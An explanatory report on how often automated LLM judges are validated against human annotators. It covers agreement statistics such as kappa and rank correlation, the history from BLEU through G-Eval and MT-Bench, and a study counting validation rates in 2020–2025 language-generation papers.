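# How often automated judges are validated against human annotators in published research

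## What it means to validate an automated judge

An automated judge is a large language model that researchers prompt to score, label or compare the outputs of AI systems, a job that people used to do. In many papers that report how often a model gave safe answers, another model decided which answers were safe. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a safety document published alongside a chat model, reports that the model scored 0.957 on a metric called "not_unsafe" in a set of deliberately difficult conversations about nonviolent illicit behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published nine months earlier, explains that for this metric, LLM-based grading models check each answer against the company's policies.

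Such a score depends on both the model that answered and the model that graded. If the grader changes, the score can change while the answers stay the same. The metric has become a "safe completion rate" in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI warns there that readers should generally not compare the new scores with those in older cards, because graders, policies and datasets change over time.

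Readers can't interpret the 95% without knowing whether people would have called the same answers safe. To validate the judge, researchers collect human verdicts on items it has also scored, compare the two sets of verdicts, and report the result. Many papers use a judge without validating it.

### Forms of judge

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge gets a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. With either method, the researcher can add a correct solution to the prompt for the judge to check against. Pairwise comparison of many systems takes many judgments, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Single-answer grading takes fewer but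 can miss small differences, and its scores may shift when the researcher changes the judge model.

Many newer judges apply a rubric, which can mean two things. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), it means a breakdown of overall quality into fine-grained criteria. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues studied rubrics that list the possible scores for the judge to choose from. They found that grading with such a list resembles a multiple-choice test, and that models favour scores at particular positions in the list.

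The judge and the human annotators need to assess the same criterion, a quality such as fluency, factual accuracy or safety, but often they do not. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) traced the criterion "fluency" through several papers that used SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings. The original annotators saw five summaries at a time, scored them from 1 to 5, and had a definition of fluency. Later papers compared those ratings with the output of judges whose prompts asked for a score from 1 to 3, a score from 1 to 100, or a choice between two summaries. One gave no definition of fluency. A judge can therefore disagree with the annotators simply because it was given different instructions.

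### Checks that resemble validation

Chehbouni and colleagues borrow the terms "reliability" and "validity" from measurement theory in the social sciences. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. A bathroom scale that always reads four kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

Running a judge several times on the same answers tests only its reliability. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives the extreme case of a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first, which would be perfectly consistent even though its choices had nothing to do with quality. Actual judges can combine near-perfect repeatability (a coefficient above 0.95, where 1 is perfect) with a severe bias of this sort. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of essay scoring, found judges "precise about scores that are wrong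 in a judge-specific direction". Averaging more runs of such a judge only estimates the wrong score more precisely. Repeatability also depended heavily on temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output. For the 11 judges tested at two temperatures, the choice of temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between runs.

Two papers agree that a repeatable judge is not necessarily valid, but they disagree about whether a valid judge must be reliable. *Reliability without Validity* treats reliability as necessary but insufficient for validity, whereas *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that, on its definitions, neither property bounds the other.

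Agreement between two judges is also weak evidence that either matches human judgment. Zheng and colleagues compared several judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous chatbots. When GPT-3.5 and Claude both picked a winner, they picked the same one 96% of the time, but they matched the human voters only 83% and 84% of the time. Two models can share a bias that people lack, such as a preference for long answers, and so agree with each other more than with people. Disagreement is more informative, because judges that differ widely cannot all be close to human judgment. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three evaluator models were given identical prompts, and their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.118 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

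A paper can also include a human evaluation that doesn't validate its judge. If annotators rate 100 answers from one experiment and the judge scores 5,000 from another, nobody can tell whether they would have agreed. Even when both rate the same answers, totals alone don't show how often they agreed. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that people called 164 of 300 sampled answers safe and GPT-4o called 150 safe. They could have agreed on anywhere from 14 to 286 answers, depending on which ones each called safe.

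Finally, some papers use cited validation, which means they rely on an earlier human comparison instead of making one for the task at hand. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI uses GPT-4o to rate answers for harmful stereotypes and supports this by saying that GPT-4o's ratings "were shown to be consistent with human ratings". The strength of this support depends on whether agreement found in one setting holds in another.

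### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it depends on counting rules, such as whether ties are included. On opening questions from MT-bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. Random guessing would have reached 50% without ties and 33% with them.

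Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the raw agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Pₑ is the sum, over all possible labels, of the share of items one rater gives that label multiplied by the share the other gives it. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" and higher ones as "almost perfect". For scores on an ordered scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises a gap of three points more than a gap of one.

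An overall kappa can hide large differences between criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges assessed replies to users who showed signs of psychosis, on seven criteria such as whether the reply validates a delusion. Average kappa against the human consensus was 0.66, but for individual criteria it ranged from 0.34 with one judge to 1.00 with another.

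Rank correlation measures whether two raters put items in the same order. Kendall's tau, for example, takes the number of pairs that both raters order the same way, subtracts the number they order differently, and divides by the number of all pairs (with adjustments for ties). Spearman's coefficient compares the items' positions in the two rankings. If people score four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, although they gave no answer the same score. That may be good enough for a paper that only ranks systems, but it doesn't support a claim that 95% of answers passed.

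Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, also fails to detect when a judge scores consistently too high or too low. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that scores everything about 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a judge could have a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of 0.45.

The usual baseline for these numbers is human–human agreement, meaning how often annotators agree with each other. Han and colleagues had three annotators score each of 1,994 answers and found an average kappa of 0.801 between them, so a judge at 0.79 agrees with annotators about as well as another person would. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports the baseline separately for each criterion. On whether an answer came from memory, five experts agreed with each other at kappas of 0.62 to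 0.88, and the judge reached 0.77. On validity, the experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, and the judge was at the bottom of that range with 0.82. Statisticians have also developed formal tests of whether a judge can replace an annotator.

### A worked example

Suppose the authors of the paper with the 95% figure validate their judge on 200 answers, with these results:

| | Humans: safe | Humans: unsafe | Total |
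|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: safe** | 172 | 18 | 190 |
| **Judge: unsafe** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The judge and the humans both pass 172 answers and both fail 2, so they agree on 174 of 200, a raw agreement of 87%. But the humans pass 90% of the answers and the judge passes 95%. If both assigned passes at random at those rates, they would both pass 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the answers and both fail 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 86%, and kappa is (0.87 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or about 0.07.

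The judge catches 2 of the 20 answers that people consider unsafe. Its sensitivity (the share of human-passed answers that it also passes) is 96%, and its specificity (the share of human-failed answers that it also fails) is 10%. A script that marked every answer safe would have higher raw agreement with people, at 90%, than this judge does. The paper would report that 5% of answers were unsafe, while people considered 10% unsafe.

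Had half of the answers been unsafe, and had the judge also failed half, the same 87% would have given a kappa of 0.74.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) contains a real case much like the invented one. People marked 48 of 1,040 answers as harmful. One automated evaluator missed 35 of these and flagged 45 that people had not marked, giving 92% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.21. It flagged 5.6% of the answers, close to the human rate of 4.6%, because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. Another judge scored answers from 1 to 5. With a cutoff of 3, it matched the human rate, but its kappa was only 0.65 because it flagged some different answers. When only the top score counted as harmful, its rate fell to 1.3% and its kappa to 0.31.

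Some researchers think kappa understates agreement when one label dominates, as it does in these data. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts reviewed a language model's annotations of 25 transcripts. The experts agreed with each other on 92.6% of labels, yet their kappa was 0.067, because almost every label was "correct". One pair agreed on 98.8% of 415 items and still had a kappa just below zero, which implies about five disagreements and no item that both experts rejected. The paper gives more weight to a prevalence-adjusted kappa, which fixes chance agreement at 50% for two labels and was 0.853 overall. For the same reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa and reports the adjusted version with Gwet's AC1, another coefficient that is more reliable when one label dominates. The psychosis study, by contrast, used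 kappa because its labels were unbalanced.

The objection has some force, since a few rare items can change kappa a lot. But on the 200 answers above, the adjusted kappa is 0.74 and AC1 is 0.85, even though the judge misses nine out of ten unsafe answers. For a claim about safety, the number of unsafe answers the judge catches is probably more useful than any of the coefficients.

### Human labels as a reference

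Validating an automated judge means comparing its verdicts with human verdicts, which are not necessarily correct. Sometimes the human verdicts are very consistent. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the scores of nine annotators correlated at 0.967 on average, so noise among them could hardly explain a large gap between their scores and a judge's. In other cases the result depends on which experts' verdicts are used as the reference. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items and with the majority of experts on 51%.

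Annotators also make mistakes, and on specialised questions they may not know the answer. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI had people check factual claims that its grader had extracted from answers, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. Staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people had. Zheng and colleagues showed annotators GPT-4's verdict whenever it differed from their own. The annotators called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. They may have missed something that GPT-4 identified, or they may have been persuaded by a fluent explanation whether or not it was right.

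Contested questions may have no single correct label. Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of hate speech, where disagreement between annotators can show how different people read a text. A judge that matches the majority label discards that information. A judge can also match many published labels without assessing the quality they are meant to record. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, evaluators built to be blind to the quality in question still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

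## From translation metrics to the first LLM judges, 2002 to 2023

Long before language models could grade text, researchers relied on automatic metrics that others had validated. The best-known is BLEU, a 2002 formula that scores a machine translation by its overlap with human translations. Its developers compared it with human ratings, and an annual competition kept testing it against rival metrics. Translation researchers commonly reported BLEU scores without testing the metric themselves.

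### BLEU and its first comparison with people

*BLEU* (Papineni et al., 2002) introduced a quick substitute for human evaluation, which could take weeks or months while developers were changing their systems daily. BLEU counts how many of a translation's words and short phrases also occur in one or more professional reference translations. Each word counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference where it appears most often. Against the reference "The cat is on the mat", this cap lowers the single-word score of "the the the the the the the" from 7 out of 7 to 2 out of 7.

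The full formula combines the share of matching runs of one, two, three and four words (p₁ to p₄):

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where c is the length of the translation and r is the length of the reference. The matches and lengths are totals for a whole test set.

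To validate BLEU, Papineni and colleagues used 50 Chinese sentences and five English translations of each, three by commercial programs and two by people. Ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers living in the United States rated all 250 translations from 1 to 5. BLEU ranked the five sources in the same order as the human judges, with scores from 0.05 for the worst program to 0.26 for a translator who was a native English speaker. In early tests, its correlation with human scores was 0.99 for Chinese to English and 0.98 for Arabic to English.

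Correlations this high are easier to reach when the material ranges from poor machine output to fluent human prose. Still, BLEU also separated the two best programs, which were only 0.114 points apart in the English speakers' ratings. Papineni and colleagues claimed agreement only for averages over a test set. They expected single-sentence scores to differ often from human judgment, because a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses credit if every reference has "economy of East Asia". The scores also depend on the number of references. One human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two.

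### Shared tests, private use

The Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual event that later became a conference, made comparing metrics with human ratings a group effort. In its metrics shared task, the organisers distribute translations from the systems in that year's translation competition, metric developers score them, and the organisers calculate how well each metric correlates with human ratings. They do this for whole systems and for single sentences, where correlations tend to be lower because errors no longer average out. For several years the human score was "direct assessment", the mean of people's ratings of a translation's quality.

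The shared task let a few organisers pay for human ratings that everyone else could cite. Citing them works as long as a paper's languages, texts and systems resemble those in the shared task, and the metric hasn't changed since it was tested. The second condition roughly holds for a fixed formula, but an LLM judge changes with the model version and the prompt.

By 2006, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn thought translation researchers relied too heavily on BLEU. They argued that a higher score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation, and gave two counterexamples to BLEU's correlation with human judgment. BLEU's formula ignores where in a sentence a match occurs, so a translation with the right phrases in a scrambled order loses only the matches that cross phrase boundaries.

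In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter (2018) examined 284 correlations from 34 papers to assess whether BLEU scores track how useful and satisfying a system is to its users. He found the papers with objective search criteria and extracted the same information from each, a method common in clinical medicine. The evidence supported using BLEU for diagnostic evaluation of translation systems, as its developers had proposed. It did not support using BLEU outside translation, for individual texts, or to test scientific hypotheses. The last restriction is serious because researchers are testing a hypothesis when they use a higher BLEU score to claim that their method is better.

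Benjamin Marie, Atsushi Fujita and Raphael Rubino annotated 769 papers by hand for *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021). The papers dated from 2010 to 2020 and came from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Each had "MT" or "translation" in its title and compared at least two translation systems. The three researchers identified reliance on BLEU over all other automatic metrics as one of the major problems in these papers. Slator, a trade publication for the translation industry, suggested that this reliance could be a root cause of the other problems.

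Researchers kept relying on BLEU and similar metrics despite the criticism. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) covers papers from four language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the machine translation papers, 81.5% reported BLEU and only 26% included a human evaluation. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 count in which more than 60% of recent papers across text generation as a whole used only BLEU or ROUGE, a similar overlap metric for summaries.

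Human evaluation also had problems. Yang and colleagues cite several reviews, including one by Howcroft and colleagues in 2020, that found inconsistent protocols and called for standard guidelines. The choice of raters alone can change a result. In the BLEU study, the English speakers rated one human translator significantly above the other, while the bilingual group saw no clear difference. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, describe an earlier experiment in which crowd workers could not distinguish stories by GPT-2, an old and weak language model, from stories by people, but English teachers clearly preferred the human ones.

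### Stories and English teachers

Chiang and Lee submitted their paper in January 2023, less than two months after the release of ChatGPT. They gave language models the same instructions, texts and questions as human raters. The main material was 200 stories that people posted on Reddit and 200 that GPT-2 wrote from the same prompts. Three certified English teachers and four models each scored every story from 1 to 5 on grammar, cohesiveness, likability and relevance to the prompt.

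On average, the teachers preferred the human-written stories on all four criteria. ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model, did too. The other two models, T0 and text-curie-001, showed no clear preference, so researchers could not assume that every language model would work as a judge.

Reviewers then asked whether the models and teachers agreed about individual stories. Chiang and Lee added the comparison for text-davinci-003, using Kendall's tau, and also calculated the average correlation between pairs of teachers:

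| Criterion | Human stories: judge and teachers | Human stories: two teachers | GPT-2 stories: judge and teachers | GPT-2 stories: two teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Cohesiveness | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Likability | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Relevance | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

The judge did about as well as a teacher on relevance and worse on grammar and cohesiveness. It did better on likability, but the teachers barely agreed with each other on that. The comparison also favours the judge, because its correlations are between the average of three model runs and the average of three teachers' ratings, while the teachers' correlations are between one person's ratings and another's. Averaging removes noise, which usually raises a correlation.

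These results support using text-davinci-003 to compare two sources of stories that differ greatly in quality, but they give little reason to trust its score for any one story.

The second task used news titles in which software had swapped words for synonyms to fool a text classifier. Teachers and ChatGPT rated 100 pairs of original and altered titles for each of three programs. Both rated the altered titles much less fluent than the originals, although ChatGPT was usually more lenient. ChatGPT also rated one program's titles more fluent than another's, by 2.42 to 2.12, while the teachers' averages were almost equal at 2.16 and 2.17. Chiang and Lee note that two of the three teachers shared ChatGPT's preference. Still, a paper that compared those two programs using only ChatGPT's ratings would have reported a difference that was absent from the average human ratings.

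Having one teacher rate 200 stories cost $140, compared with less than $5 for the model. The human ratings took over a week to collect, while the model's took a few hours. Chiang and Lee recommended LLM judges for quick checks during development and human evaluation before a system's release. They advised against using the models as judges for tasks that involve factual knowledge.

### G-Eval and borrowed ratings

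Liu and colleagues tested their judge on human ratings that other researchers had collected in three datasets. SummEval has ratings of summaries, Topical-Chat has ratings of chatbot replies, and QAGS records whether news summaries are factually consistent with their articles. Later papers also compared judges with SummEval's fluency ratings, using widely varying prompts.

G-Eval is a way of prompting a model. The researcher describes the task and the criterion, the model writes a list of evaluation steps, and it then follows the steps and gives a score. Because models tend to repeat the same whole number, G-Eval weights each possible score sᵢ by the probability p(sᵢ) that the model gives it:

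score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

If a model gives a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4, the summary gets 3.4. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them from 20 answers to each prompt.

They compared G-Eval with older metrics, including UniEval, a smaller model that its developers had trained as an evaluator. The average Spearman correlations with human ratings were:

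| Dataset | G-Eval with GPT-4 | G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | UniEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.514 | 0.401 | 0.474 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.588 | 0.585 | 0.417 |
| QAGS | 0.611 | 0.461 | 0.575 |

With GPT-4 as the judge, G-Eval beat the older metrics on all three datasets. It beat ROUGE by a wide margin, with ROUGE variants averaging between 0.165 and 0.205 on SummEval. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, G-Eval fell behind UniEval on both summary datasets, so the result depended on the model as much as on the method.

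A correlation of 0.514 also leaves a lot of disagreement. Liu and colleagues report neither the number of rated items nor the human–human agreement for these datasets, so readers can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from noise in the ratings. They showed that G-Eval was better than earlier metrics, but not that it was as good as a person.

Liu and colleagues do report how well human annotators agreed in a separate experiment, which compared summaries by freelance writers with summaries by GPT-3.5. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07, where, as with kappa, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4 gave the GPT-3.5 summaries higher average scores even where people had preferred the freelancers' versions. Liu and colleagues suggest that good summaries are hard to tell apart, or that GPT-4 scores summaries by the same criteria GPT-3.5 uses to write them. If the second explanation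 is right, such a judge is poorly suited to experiments that compare machine text with human text.

Other work from 2023 found that how well LLM judges agreed with human scores depended on the dataset, even within summarization. In *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023), ChatGPT achieved the best correlations yet on most SummEval criteria. On RealSumm, where the human score records how much of the key content a summary covers, one version of the ChatGPT judge reached a Spearman correlation of only 0.195, while ROUGE-1, which counts overlapping words, reached 0.498. Word overlap is probably a decent guide to coverage, even if it has faults as a measure of coherence. The survey *GPTEval* (2023) adds a third dataset, NewsRoom, on which ChatGPT did worse than BARTScore, an older neural metric that it had narrowly beaten on SummEval.

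*Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) reported that GPT-4 marked summaries down for reasons unrelated to the criterion it was scoring and was often too generous. GPT-4 gave all 100 summaries from one system full marks for consistency, which made it impossible to calculate a correlation.

### The source of "over 80% agreement"

The best-known result of that year comes from Zheng and colleagues, who reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Six chat models answered the 80 questions in MT-bench, on subjects including writing, roleplay, maths and coding. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, then cast about 3,000 votes choosing between pairs of answers. Zheng and colleagues also sampled 3,000 votes by Chatbot Arena users from 2,114 IP addresses.

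They defined agreement as the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen person give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. If its verdict changed, they counted it as a tie. They then calculated agreement over all votes, and again over only those cases in which both sides had named a winner:

| | Ties included | Ties excluded |
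|---|---|---|
| MT-bench, opening questions: GPT-4 and humans | 66% | 85% |
| MT-bench, opening questions: two humans | 63% | 81% |
| MT-bench, follow-up questions: GPT-4 and humans | 66% | 85% |
| MT-bench, follow-up questions: two humans | 67% | 82% |
| Chatbot Arena: GPT-4 and users | 64% | 87% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

Every figure above 80% excludes ties, which are cases where a person saw no winner or GPT-4 had no stable preference. Excluding them removes more than a third of the votes, leaving 859 of 1,343 for the opening questions and 1,944 of 3,066 for Chatbot Arena. The MT-bench instructions also asked raters to use the tie button sparingly, so raters may have picked winners where they saw little difference.

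GPT-4's apparent lead over human raters comes partly from how agreement is defined, as Zheng and colleagues explain. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, so human–human agreement is 33%. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, or 67%. Any judge that usually sides with the majority can beat the human baseline in this way. Zheng and colleagues therefore also compared GPT-4 with the majority vote on each question. With ties included, GPT-4 matched the majority on 67% of opening questions, compared with 81% for individual raters, although each rater's own vote counts towards the majority.

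Average agreement also depends on which chatbots are compared. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time on pairs of models with similar win rates, and nearly 100% of the time on the most unequal pairs. Some of the pairs in MT-bench were very unequal, because the six models ranged from GPT-4 itself to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as a chat assistant. A researcher comparing two versions of the same model should expect agreement closer to 70%.

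A judge that does well on average can still do badly on some kinds of question. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions, each with answers from two chatbots shown in both orders. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When they first had GPT-4 solve each problem separately and put its solution in the prompt, the failures dropped to 3.

All of this concerns general preferences between chatbots. The prompt asked for a single verdict covering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, so the 80% figure does not apply to any one of them. The evaluation was in English, as *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) points out. It was good evidence for using GPT-4 to rank English-language chatbots of clearly different quality by how much people would like their answers.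 For other languages, criteria or judge models, it was at most a reason to run a similar test.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had largely neglected safety. They expected that changing the prompt would extend the method to honesty and harmlessness, but did not test this. Four months later, *Constructive Large Language Models Alignment with Diverse Feedback* (2023) cited their paper to justify having GPT-4 score answers from 1 to 5 for alignment with human values.

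## Language-generation papers, 2020 to 2025: how many checked their judges

After 2023, researchers who wanted to use an LLM judge could cite Zheng and colleagues or make a new comparison with human verdicts. In the largest count of papers that made a new comparison, Yang and colleagues found that 254 of the 679 papers using an automated judge (37.4%) compared its verdicts with human ones. The figure in their abstract, fewer than 8%, is the same 254 papers as a share of all the language-generation papers in the count, most of which used no judge.

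### Counting with language models

Yang and colleagues collected 14,171 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at four conferences. ACL, EMNLP and NAACL are large conferences on language processing in general, and INLG is a small one on text generation. Language models did most of the reading. After software had converted each PDF to plain text, three open models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B) answered four yes-or-no questions about the paper:

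- Does it address a language-generation task?
- Does it score the generated text with automatic metrics?
- Does it use a language model to judge the generated text?
- Do people evaluate the generated text?

Each model had to quote a passage as evidence for each yes, and the majority answer counted. This left 8,665 papers on language generation. A fourth model, DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, then checked the answers for these papers against the full text. The model calls cost about $50 in total.

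Yang and colleagues then narrowed the set to tasks that produce open-ended text. They dropped 15 common tasks whose output a program can often run or compare with a known answer, such as classification, code generation and mathematical reasoning. They kept the 30 most frequent of the remaining tasks, which gave 3,334 papers. Dialogue, machine translation and summarization each appear in roughly a quarter of these papers, and question answering in 14%.

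Of these papers, 433 used both a judge and human evaluation. The fourth model reread them to check whether the authors had compared the two. Under its prompt, a paper counted as validating its judge only if it compared both evaluations on the same outputs and reported a figure for agreement or correlation. A paper did not count if the authors ran the evaluations separately or compared them only in words. The prompt set no minimum number of human labels, and a paper counted even if its judge agreed poorly with people.

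### From under 1% to 46%

Of the 3,334 papers, fewer than 1% of those published before 2023 used an automated judge, compared with 46% of those published in 2025. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, so by 2025 judges were more common than human annotators. The share using automatic metrics stayed near 95% throughout. In 2025, 16% of all papers validated a judge.

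The use of automated judges varied by task. Translation researchers hardly used them until 2025, while 137 of the 462 question-answering papers from the whole period did. Papers also used judges and people to rate somewhat different criteria. Human annotators most often rated fluency, which isn't among the ten most common criteria for judges. The absence of harmful content is among the ten most common for judges but not for people. In 47 dialogue papers, a judge, usually GPT-4 or GPT-4o, explicitly scored safety. If the annotators in such a paper rate only fluency, their ratings can't validate the judge's safety scores.

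### One count, three percentages

The number of papers that validated a judge is 254 in every row of this table:

| Denominator | Papers | Share that validated a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Papers using both a judge and human evaluation | 433 | 58.7% |
| Papers using a judge | 679 | 37.4% |
| All language-generation papers in the count | 3,334 | 7.6% |

The "fewer than 8%" figure is a share of all 3,334 papers, not just those that used a judge. No judge was used in 2,655 of the papers, so they had nothing to validate, and many of them appeared before LLM judges existed. Even if every paper with a judge had validated it, the figure would have been only 20%.

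Trends are also hard to read from shares of all papers, because those shares rise when more papers use judges. In 2025, 16% of papers validated a judge, against 8% for the whole period, because many more papers used judges. Of the 46% of 2025 papers that used one, only about 35% validated it. That is slightly below the 37.4% for all six years, so papers that used judges before 2025 validated them a little more often.

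The 58.7% figure, by contrast, is too high because it leaves out 246 papers that used a judge but had no human evaluation. These are the papers where a check matters most. The appropriate figure for how often researchers who use a judge also validate it is 37.4%.

In total, 425 papers used a judge without validating it. Of these, 246 (58%) had no human evaluation. The other 179 had human ratings but did not explicitly compare them with the judge's, although in most of these papers the judge and the annotators shared at least one criterion.

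Yang, Feldhus and colleagues released a first version of the study in January 2026 as *Order in the Evaluation Court*. It had the same main counts, with 254 validating papers out of 3,334, or out of the 433 that used both kinds of evaluation. Its abstract called explicit validation scarce, with "<8% of papers comparing the two". A reader could easily take this to mean that fewer than 8% of the papers using both had compared them, when the actual share was 58.7%.

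In the final version, published in the EMNLP proceedings in October 2026, Yang and colleagues drop that phrase and add the 37.4%. In the first version they called the use of human evaluation relatively stable except in question answering, but in the final one they report an overall decline from 51% to 43% and try to explain it. Both versions give 433 as 12.3% of 3,334, but it is 13.0%.

### How far the count could be off

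Language models did the counting, so the count also needs to be checked against human annotations. Yang and colleagues made several such checks.

Eleven language-processing researchers answered the four questions for 110 papers that the models had classed as language generation. Two researchers read each paper, and a third settled disagreements. On judge use, the models' final answers matched the researchers' for 95% of papers, while the first two researchers matched each other for 89%. The models matched the researchers for 90% of papers on human evaluation, but for only 77% on whether the paper was about language generation. Researchers also read 120 papers that the models had classed as not about language generation, and both readers agreed with the models on 117.

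The models found every paper in the sample that used a judge, but 5 of the 31 papers they flagged (16%) did not use one. If the 679 papers contained the same proportion of errors, only about 570 would have used a judge, and 45% of those would have validated it. The true correction is probably smaller, because the task filter later removed many of the misclassified papers. The distinction between a judge and an automatic metric that uses a trained model is also blurry, and annotators did not always agree on it, which adds some uncertainty.

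The label for whether a paper validated its judge is less reliable. Nine researchers checked it on 90 papers, again with two readers for each. The two readers agreed on only 75.6% of the papers (kappa 0.45). Yang and colleagues then merged the readers' findings, counting any comparison that either reader found. The model matched these merged answers for 88.9% of papers (kappa 0.67).

The model found validation in 72 of the 90 papers and the merged readers found it in 70, and they agreed on 80. So the model was wrong on 6 of the 72 papers where it found validation and missed validation in 4 of the other 18. If those error rates held across all 433 papers, about 273 would have validated their judge, slightly more than the published 254.

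Requiring both readers to find a comparison changes the result much more. They disagreed about 22 papers, all of which count as validating in the merged answers. Under the stricter standard, only 48 of the 90 papers would qualify. Applying this to the full count gives between 169 and 195 validating papers.

| Assumption | Validating papers | Papers using a judge | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 254 | 679 | 37% |
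| Corrected for the model's errors on validation | 273 | 679 | 40% |
| Both readers must find a comparison | 169–195 | 679 | 25–29% |
| Corrected for papers wrongly flagged as using a judge | 254 | 570 | 45% |

These corrections are rough because they all rest on small samples, one of them 18 papers. They suggest that between a quarter and just under half of the papers that used a judge validated it. Most of that range comes from differences over what counts as validation and which papers count as using a judge, rather than from the model misreading papers.

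Converting the PDFs to text also destroyed most of the tables. The readers found an average of 13.86 comparisons between a judge and people per paper, while the model found 4.31. Yang and colleagues therefore used the model only to decide whether a paper contained a comparison, and took their figures on the strength of agreement from 70 papers that people had read. The loss of tables should affect the yes-or-no answer less, because authors who compare a judge with people usually mention it in the text as well, but it could still hide a validation that appears only in an appendix table.

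The count may also miss papers that tested their judges on existing human ratings, as Liu and colleagues did with G-Eval. The search covered only papers in which people evaluated the generated text, and a paper that relied on existing ratings might appear to have no human evaluation.

The results also apply to only part of the field. The models classified 14% of all 14,171 papers, or about 1,980, as using a judge. Two thirds of these fall outside the 3,334 papers because they deal with less common tasks or with excluded ones such as instruction following, so the count gives no validation rate for them. It also excludes machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, where Zheng and colleagues published their paper.

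### Judges alongside human evaluation

Of the 679 papers that used a judge, 64% also included human evaluation, compared with 48% of the other 2,655. This is some evidence against the idea that researchers were replacing people with judges. However, human evaluation declined as judges spread, and Yang and colleagues describe a "potential substitution effect" in dialogue, summarization and question answering.

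This could simply reflect the kinds of paper that use judges. To account for that, Yang and colleagues ran a modified Poisson regression, which estimates the ratio by which each factor multiplies the probability of a yes-or-no outcome while holding the others constant. The outcome was whether a paper included human evaluation, and the factors were judge use, year, conference and the four most common tasks. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

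| Factor | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a judge | 1.28 | 1.16–1.41 |
| Published in 2025 (compared with 2020) | 0.86 | 0.74–1.00 |
| Machine translation | 0.49 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Question answering | 0.51 | 0.43–0.61 |
| Summarization | 1.15 | 1.02–1.30 |
| Dialogue | 1.16 | 1.02–1.31 |

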